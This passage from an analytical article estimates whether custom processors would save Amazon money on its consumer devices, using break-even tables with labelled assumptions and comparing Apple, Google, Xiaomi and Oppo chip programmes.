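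Some of Amazon's price increases look large for the parts involved. In *Amazon’s Kindle Price Hikes Are the Most Obscene Casualty*, Barr (2026) pointed out that the Kindle Colorsoft went up by 38.5% although it has only 2 GB of memory and 16 GB of storage. He also questioned whether the 16 GB in a basic Kindle could now be worth $40 more. Amazon may have used the shortage to move closer to a profit on products it had been selling too cheaply. It left Ring prices unchanged and didn't explain why.

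AI spending is therefore putting pressure on Amazon's device business, but the best-documented cause is the price of memory, not the pressure on cash that Kuo described. Both the internal forecast and the public statement cite memory prices, which Amazon is helping to push up. Those prices also affect its data centres. Herrera reports that Jassy raised the capital spending plan by $20 billion because of higher memory costs.

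### Which costs a custom processor would change

A custom processor saves money most directly by removing the supplier's margin. MediaTek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was a little under 50% in 2024. On the hypothetical $12 processor from earlier, that would be about $6. Amazon couldn't keep all of it, because it would have to pay Alchip for its work and pay royalties to the licensors of processor cores. MediaTek's margin also pays for designing the chip and for the engineers who maintain its software, and Amazon would have to take over that work.

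Amazon could also leave out circuits its products don't use. The Amlogic chip in the 2022 Fire TV Cube measures about 82 square millimetres, so roughly 790 would fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Assuming a finished wafer costs $4,000, each chip would cost about $5 before packaging and testing. Shrinking the chip by a tenth would save about 50 cents per chip, or $20 million a year on 40 million chips. This saving is useful but much smaller than the supplier's margin.

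In most devices, the working memory and storage are separate chips that Amazon has to buy from memory makers at the market price, whoever designed the processor. A custom processor can reduce memory costs only by needing less memory. Amazon claimed that the AZ1 used 85% less memory for speech processing, which suggests that this is possible for a single task, but the company did not say how much less memory went into the speaker.

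The cloud bill for Alexa+ is the largest cost that a new chip might affect, though the effect would again be indirect. Amazon has been trying to reduce this bill through changes on its servers. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), which summarises the Business Insider report, says Amazon has been replacing Anthropic's Claude with its own models, storing answers for reuse, and giving more requests a fixed response so that fewer need a large model. Those changes reach every Alexa+ user at once, including people with an old Echo, while a new chip helps only in newly sold devices.

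If $1.7 billion is a year's bill, cutting it by 7% would save $119 million. Saving that much with a device chip would be hard, because the requests a cheap speaker could handle locally, such as turning on a light, are also among the cheapest for a server to handle. The chip would have to take over far more than 7% of all requests. Part of the bill may also be what the devices business pays AWS, in which case some of the saving would only move money from one part of Amazon to another.

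Saving on cloud use also makes it harder to save on memory, because moving more of Alexa's work into the home requires devices with more memory to hold the models. This might have been worthwhile when memory was cheap, but at 2026 prices, Amazon could easily spend more on memory for each speaker than it saves on servers.

### How long a custom chip takes to pay for itself

Neither Kuo nor Amazon has published a design cost or a saving per chip, so a break-even calculation can show how much the result depends on each input but not how much Amazon will save.

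| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of designs | 3 | Assumption |
| Cost of each design | $60 million | Assumption |
| Saving per chip | $3 | Assumption; half of the $6 margin estimated above |
| Chips a year, full conversion | 40 million | Kuo's estimate |
| Chips a year, partial conversion | 10 million | Assumption |

Three designs at $60 million each cost $180 million. At full volume, 40 million chips a year, saving $3 per chip saves Amazon $120 million a year, so it recovers the design cost in 18 months. At 10 million chips a year, it saves only $30 million a year and needs six years.

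The payback time depends as much on the saving per chip as on the volume. At full volume, payback takes four and a half years if Amazon saves $1 a chip, and nine months if it saves $6, which would mean keeping the supplier's entire margin.

Eighteen months is also optimistic because Amazon would not reach 40 million chips a year immediately. If it shipped 5 million in the first year, 15 million in the second, 30 million in the third and 40 million in the fourth, it would save $150 million in the first three years and recover the $180 million about three months later. Counting two years of design work before the first sale, that is more than five years after the project started.

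By then some of the chips would need replacing. AI models and video formats change, so a chip designed in 2025 may not suit a product launched in 2030. If every redesign costs as much as the original, design becomes a permanent annual expense.

| Redesign every | Design cost per year | Result at 40 million chips a year | Result at 10 million chips a year | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
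| 4 years | $45 million | Saves $75 million a year | Loses $15 million a year | 15 million a year |
| 3 years | $60 million | Saves $60 million a year | Loses $30 million a year | 20 million a year |
| 2 years | $90 million | Saves $30 million a year | Loses $60 million a year | 30 million a year |

At 10 million chips a year, the project would have paid for itself in six years without the cost of revisions, but with it the project never breaks even. Amazon could avoid this by making smaller revisions. If revising each chip every three years cost $20 million instead of $60 million (another assumption), the break-even volume would fall to about 7 million chips a year.

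Even if the three designs save money on average, one of them may not recover its cost. Suppose one design goes into 25 million devices a year, the second into 10 million and the third into 5 million. The first pays for itself in about 10 months and the second in two years. The third saves $15 million a year, so over a three-year life it recovers only $45 million of its $60 million cost. A company interested only in saving money would make the first two chips and keep buying the third. If cost is Amazon's motive, this is a good reason to doubt that it will convert every product.

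MediaTek could also respond by lowering its prices. A discount of $2 a chip on 40 million chips would save Amazon $80 million a year without any design work, compared with $60 million from designing its own chips and replacing them every three years. Amazon might therefore gain most by developing its own chips far enough to convince MediaTek that it might switch, and then accepting the discount. In that case, Kuo's sources could have described a real project whose chips never reach most of the devices.

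Even the full $120 million would make almost no difference to Amazon as a whole, so the company could not expect chips for speakers and e-readers to pay for its data centres. The sum is about 0.05% of planned capital spending for 2026 and about 0.2% of the $57.2 billion fall in free cash flow in the year to September 2026.

The same amount matters much more to the devices business, where it would cover about a fifth of the forecast gross loss. The memory shortage has put Panay's team $174 million off its target. Kuo's explanation is more believable as an account of pressure on managers to cut their own costs than as an account of how Amazon would fund AI. However, raising prices, as Amazon did in August, would be a quicker way for the team to meet its 2026 target.

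### Control over features and timing

Panay's reasons were about how the hardware and software fit together, while Android Authority mentions both that fit and the savings. With its own chips, Amazon could add circuits that only Echo speakers need and decide for itself when to replace a chip.

In its September 2026 history of its server chips, Amazon says that every generation began with a customer workload that needed something better, and that its designers rely on data from real workloads instead of benchmarks. An Echo team could work the same way, for example by studying the rooms and noises in which speakers miss the wake word and designing audio circuits for those cases. But Amazon wrote the history to promote its cloud, and it doesn't cover device chips.

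A feature could easily be worth more than $3 a device. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better assistant persuaded one buyer in 20 to join Prime, Amazon's paid membership, and that Amazon earned $60 a year from each new member. The feature would then bring in $3 per device every year, while the cheaper processor saves $3 only once.

Amazon has offered some evidence that Alexa has this sort of effect. In its second-quarter results, it said that American customers who have tried Alexa+ are joining Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate. That doesn't show that Alexa+ caused them to join, because people who try a new Amazon assistant may already be keener on Amazon. Kanebridge News also reports that, in pitches to senior managers, the devices team would claim the top end of the range of estimates for downstream impact. Because the case for control is harder to check than the case for lower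 costs, it is easier to exaggerate.

A company trying to save money would keep each chip in use for years and start with cheap devices that sell in large numbers, such as Fire TV Sticks, while a company that wanted new features would start with its better speakers and displays. Amazon did the latter in 2025, when it put AZ3 chips in four Echo devices and kept buying MediaTek processors for its streaming sticks. The 2026 Echo Dot fits either motive, because it gained conversation detection and probably sells in large numbers.

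Control is a weaker explanation for some of the products on Kuo's list. A Kindle has no microphone array or camera, so it is hard to see which feature would justify a new processor. A lower price would be a better reason, if the Kindle could share a design with another product or sell enough units by itself. Amazon may well have started making its own chips to add features and now be using them in more products to save money. An Amazon processor in the basic Kindle would support Kuo's explanation much more than another one in an Echo Show.

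## How long other companies took to replace bought-in chips

Kuo says Amazon will start replacing bought-in chips in 2027 but doesn't say when it will finish. Apple, Google, Xiaomi and Oppo have tried to do the same in their phones. Apple now designs every main processor it uses, while Oppo closed its chip business without selling any main processors. Their histories give a rough idea of how long Amazon might need and what could make it stop.

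### Apple's processors and modems

Apple bought P.A. Semi, a Californian chip designer, for $278 million in April 2008. Steve Jobs introduced the A4 processor with the first iPad in January 2010. Guynn (2010) reported that Apple had until then relied on Samsung for the iPhone's chips and Intel for the iMac's.

Apple managed this in two years partly because it didn't design everything. The A4 had a standard Arm processor core and still depended heavily on Samsung's technology, according to Interconnected, a newsletter that translated a Chinese profile of Xiaomi's chip team. Apple introduced its own processor core with the A6 in 2012 and its own graphics with the A11 in 2017. *Design team execs left Apple to form startup* (Clarke, 2010) reported, about a week after the iPad's unveiling, that several designers from the team Apple had bought had already left.

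Apple quickly switched its new iPhones and iPads to its own processors but took longer with its Macs. It sold its first Mac with an Apple processor in November 2020 and replaced the last Intel model in June 2023, more than 13 years after it unveiled the A4 processor.

The modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network, took longer to develop. Apple bought Intel's modem business for $1 billion in July 2019 and gained about 2,200 employees. It didn't expect the purchase to supply modems for the next few years of iPhones, because it had signed a multi-year deal with Qualcomm that April (Pressman, 2019). Apple had good reason to want to leave Qualcomm eventually. It reportedly paid around $6 billion to settle a dispute with Qualcomm and agreed to pay $9 for each future iPhone (iFixit, *Why'd Apple Bother Making Its Own Modem?*). Analysts at the time thought the $9 was a patent royalty,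 which Apple might still have to pay if it designed its own modem.

Apple's first modem, the C1, appeared in February 2025, more than five and a half years after the Intel deal. It came in the iPhone 16e, priced at $599 (Fortune, 2025). TechInsights says the C1 is not a direct successor to Intel's last design, so Apple seems to have redone much of the work it had bought.

Qualcomm still supplies some of Apple's modems. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Max in U.S. Equipped With Qualcomm's Snapdragon X80 Modem* (2026) cites a teardown that found a Qualcomm modem in the American version of the phone. The Pro Max has Apple's C2 modem in every other country, as do the iPhone 18 Pro and the iPhone Duo.

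### Google's Tensor

When Google confirmed its Tensor processor in 2021, it said it had been working on the chip for four years, PhoneArena reported. Tensor first appeared in the Pixel 6 phone that October. Google described the chip as its own design, but Frumusanu (2021), in *Google's Tensor inside of Pixel 6, Pixel 6 Pro*, found that it used a lot of Samsung technology, including the modem and the parts that managed power and clock signals and controlled memory. The chip's internal identification number also followed the scheme Samsung uses for its own Exynos processors.

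Arm designed the processor cores and graphics. Google contributed the AI accelerator, some of the image processing, the audio block and a decoder for one video format, and it decided how the chip's parts would connect. Frumusanu called the chip "semi-custom". TechInsights' *Pixel 6 Packs Semicustom Processor* traces it to an unreleased Exynos chip to which Google had added its own blocks. Amazon's AZ2 seems to have been developed in a similar way, though Amazon probably did less of the work.

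Google worked with Samsung on the first four generations of its Tensor chip. The G5, released in the Pixel 10 in 2025, was the first made without Samsung, and Google says it designed the chip for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Android Authority's *How Google built the Pixel 10's Tensor G5 without Samsung's help* (2025), which relied on a source inside Google, says Google designed the whole camera pipeline, the memory controller, and the power and clock blocks. Google still licensed processor cores from Arm, graphics from Imagination Technologies and most of the standard connections from Synopsys. It also replaced its own video decoder with one licensed from another company. Google therefore had more suppliers after leaving Samsung, each providing a smaller part of the chip.

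Android Authority argues that Google was right to begin with Samsung, because this let it develop its own blocks years before it could design the rest of a chip. By August 2026 Google had reached the Tensor G6. According to Triggs (2026), in *Is the Pixel 11's Tensor G6 actually a good upgrade*, the G6 has Arm cores, licensed graphics and, reportedly, a MediaTek modem. If the modem report is correct, MediaTek won some of Google's business after Google began designing its own processors. Google doesn't appear to have published what Tensor cost.

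### Xiaomi and Oppo

Xiaomi has tried twice to replace bought-in processors. The first attempt began in 2014, when it set up a chip company called Pinecone, whose Surge S1 processor appeared in 2017 in the Xiaomi 5C. Xiaomi sold only about 600,000 of those phones, according to TechNode (2025). It postponed the next chip indefinitely and then stopped work on main processors. Interconnected says part of the problem was that Pinecone was a joint venture in Nanjing, far from Xiaomi's headquarters in Beijing, and that its engineers didn't work closely enough with the phone teams.

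Xiaomi started again in early 2021 with a chip team inside its phone division. It sent the layout of the XRING O1 to the factory in January 2024, received the first chips that May and spent another year testing them and adapting software before the O1 went on sale in May 2025. The O1's processor cores are standard Arm designs and its modem comes from another company, but Xiaomi changed more than 480 of the small standard circuits in the processor section.

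*Xiaomi to unveil 3nm chip for smartphones* (Ma, 2025) puts Xiaomi's total investment at 13.5 billion yuan ($1.9 billion) by the end of April 2025. The tape-out alone cost $20 million, according to DIGITIMES. Chief executive Lei Jun said at the launch that if Xiaomi sold only a million units, research would cost more than $1,000 per phone.

In April 2026 he announced that the O1 had passed a million shipments across one phone model and two tablet models, TechNode (2026) reported. AsiaOne's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources who put phone sales at only about 150,000. Spreading 13.5 billion yuan over a million devices gives 13,500 yuan each, about ten times the average price of a Xiaomi phone in the first half of 2026. This overstates the cost of the O1, because the money also went into building a team of more than 2,500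 people who can design later chips.

Xiaomi kept Qualcomm's processor in its main flagship, the Xiaomi 17. In August 2026 it announced the O3, a successor to the O1, for a folding phone with a reported shipment target of 200,000 to 300,000 units. Xiaomi sold 65 million phones in the first half of that year, so nearly all of its phones still use bought-in processors. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi unveils Xring O3 as it expands in-house chip push* (2026), the company is continuing to develop its own chips to control key components and rely less on suppliers.

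Oppo founded its chip unit, Zeku, in August 2019 and also began with one specialised task. Zeku's MariSilicon X, from late 2021, processed camera images alongside a bought-in main processor. According to Asia Times, media reports in February 2023 said Oppo's own main processor would tape out in the second quarter and enter mass production in the third.

Oppo closed Zeku on 12 May 2023. Oppo had invested more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in it, and it dismissed nearly 3,000 engineers, the South China Morning Post reported. Oppo blamed the global economy and the phone market, according to TechNode (2023). Caixin's *In Depth* (2023) reported that the real causes may have been slow progress on the main processor and poor collaboration between departments. Asia Times relayed online speculation that the tape-out had failed, but there is no good evidence for that.

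### How the timescales compare

| Project | Start | First product | Time taken | Bought-in chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple processors | April 2008 | iPad, April 2010 | 2 years | No main processors |
| Apple modems | July 2019 | iPhone 16e, February 2025 | 5.6 years | Qualcomm modem in the US iPhone 18 Pro Max |
| Google Tensor | About 2017 | Pixel 6, October 2021 | About 4 years | Modem, reportedly from MediaTek |
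| Xiaomi Surge | 2014 | Xiaomi 5C, 2017 | About 2.5 years | Project abandoned |
| Xiaomi XRING | Early 2021 | Xiaomi 15S Pro, May 2025 | Just over 4 years | Main processors in nearly all phones |
| Oppo Zeku | August 2019 | No main processor | Closed after 3.75 years | All main processors |

Apple's start dates are the dates of purchases, while Google's comes from its own rough statement, so a difference of a year or less between projects means little. Still, most of the projects took longer than the two or three years an experienced team usually needs for a chip, because the companies had to hire people and learn the work. Apple was quicker with the A4 because it bought a team and used a lot of Samsung's technology.

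Google is the best comparison for judging the 2027 date. It took four years to move from a chip built largely on Samsung's technology to one without it. Amazon announced the AZ1 in 2020, so a first processor of its own in 2027 would come seven years after it began working on device chips with MediaTek, which is a believable pace. The date would be much less believable if Amazon had worked only on its accelerator until 2025, because none of these companies produced a main processor less than two years after starting.

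Replacing bought-in chips across a whole product range tends to take longer. Google moved its new phones to Tensor within about a year, but it had only a few models, and its watches went on sale with chips from Samsung and then Qualcomm. Apple took more than a decade to extend its own chips to the Mac, and Xiaomi has barely begun. If Amazon introduced its first wholly owned processor in 2027 and had converted every product on Kuo's list by 2030, that would be very fast by these standards.

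Xiaomi and Oppo both had trouble getting chip designers and phone designers to work together, and both abandoned their projects before the chips had earned back much of their cost. They could still buy processors, so stopping didn't leave them without phones to sell. Amazon could likewise keep buying from MediaTek. Kuo thinks a shortage of cash is the reason for Amazon's programme, but that shortage could equally lead Amazon to cancel it, because the programme won't save money for several years.

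These examples can't show how often companies succeed at replacing bought-in chips. They are well known because the companies are famous and the projects were large, and a company that drops a small chip project seldom announces it. Including other cases, such as LG, which put its own Nuclun processor in one phone in 2014 and never sold a successor, would change the proportion that succeeded. The examples do show that a company with a decade of chip experience can take more than five years to develop an unfamiliar chip, and that a company can spend over a billion dollars and then give up.

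### Why Amazon's devices are different

These companies were all making chips for phones, which sell for hundreds of dollars, while a Fire TV Stick HD costs $39.99. At the $3 saving per chip assumed in the earlier break-even calculation, Amazon would need to make about 630 million chips to recover as much as Xiaomi had spent by April 2025. Even at Kuo's 40 million a year, that would take almost 16 years. Amazon's plan makes financial sense only if its chips cost far less to design than a flagship phone processor.

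A speaker or streaming stick doesn't need a mobile modem, and most of Amazon's products can use older and cheaper manufacturing processes than the 3-nanometre process Xiaomi chose. Amazon also doesn't have to match Apple's speed every year.

Low prices create a different difficulty, though. A Xiaomi insider quoted by Interconnected argued that a phone company should start with a flagship processor, a lesson Xiaomi had learned from the Surge S1, because competition among suppliers of mid-range chips leaves no room for a new one to stand out. The argument applies well to Fire TV Sticks and basic Kindles, because MediaTek can already supply cheap, adequate chips for them. It applies less to Echo speakers, because few other companies need a chip that can detect speech from across a noisy kitchen.

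People also probably keep speakers, e-readers and doorbells for longer than phones. This reduces the number of chips Amazon needs each year, which makes many separate designs harder to justify. But it also means Amazon could sell speakers with the same chip for four or five years and pay for fewer redesigns, whereas Xiaomi plans to upgrade its phone chip annually. Amazon would then have to maintain the chip's software for perhaps another five years.

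Unlike Xiaomi and Oppo when they started, Amazon has a chip organisation that has been designing server processors for years. Some of that experience would help with device chips, especially in managing contractors and checking designs. Apple's modem suggests that the benefit may be limited, since Apple had been selling its own processors for nine years when it bought Intel's modem business. Amazon's server-chip designers also work for its cloud division. To design a chip for a Ring doorbell, they would need to work closely with the doorbell team, and Xiaomi's Pinecone and Oppo's Zeku had trouble working that closely with device teams.

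### One design for several products

Amazon could reduce the cost by using one chip in several product families. The AZ3 Pro is already in a speaker and two smart displays. The simplest method is to include everything any of the products needs and switch off the parts a device doesn't use. Amazon would pay for some wasted silicon in each device but not for another design.

Sharing is cheaper as long as

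*w* × *V* < *D*

where *w* is the cost of the wasted silicon in each device, *V* is the number of those devices sold over the chip's life, and *D* is the cost of a separate design. Take the earlier assumption of $60 million for a design, and a product that sells 10 million units a year for three years. Sharing then saves money if the waste is below $2 a device.

On the assumptions used earlier for the Fire TV Cube's chip, silicon costs about 6 cents per square millimetre. An unused video decoder of 5 square millimetres would waste about 30 cents a device, so sharing a chip between products would be well worth it. If a product that needed only a very small chip got one 60 square millimetres too large, the waste would be about $3.60, and a separate design would be cheaper. This estimate leaves out battery life, which could rule out a shared chip for a Kindle or a wireless doorbell whatever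 the silicon costs.

Apple's HomePod mini speaker runs on an Apple Watch chip, and its Apple TV boxes use iPhone processors. Sales of watches and phones had already paid for most of the design work, so Apple got capable chips for the speaker and the television box for little more than the cost of making them. Amazon can't easily do the same because it has no phone or watch, and its most expensive new tablet uses a MediaTek processor.

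Amazon could instead reuse parts of a design, as it seems to have done with the AZ2, which appeared in chips from both Amlogic and MediaTek. Designing an accelerator once saves front-end work, but each new chip still needs its own layout, masks and testing. Xiaomi makes separate chips for products that are too different to share one. It used the O1 in phones and tablets but made a simpler chip, the T1, for a watch, as Zhang (2025) reported. It plans to introduce separate chips for AI acceleration and for cars in 2027, according to China Daily's *Xiaomi launches three self-developed chips* (2026).

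Fire TV players and Echo Show displays look like the easiest products to put on a shared chip. Both decode video and run apps, and Amazon has already bought closely related Amlogic chips for the Echo Show 15 and the Fire TV Cube. Echo speakers could use a smaller chip with the same accelerator and audio circuits. Ring and Blink cameras could share a low-power design, although battery models need much more careful power management than wired ones. The Kindle fits none of these groups, so Amazon might keep buying its processor.
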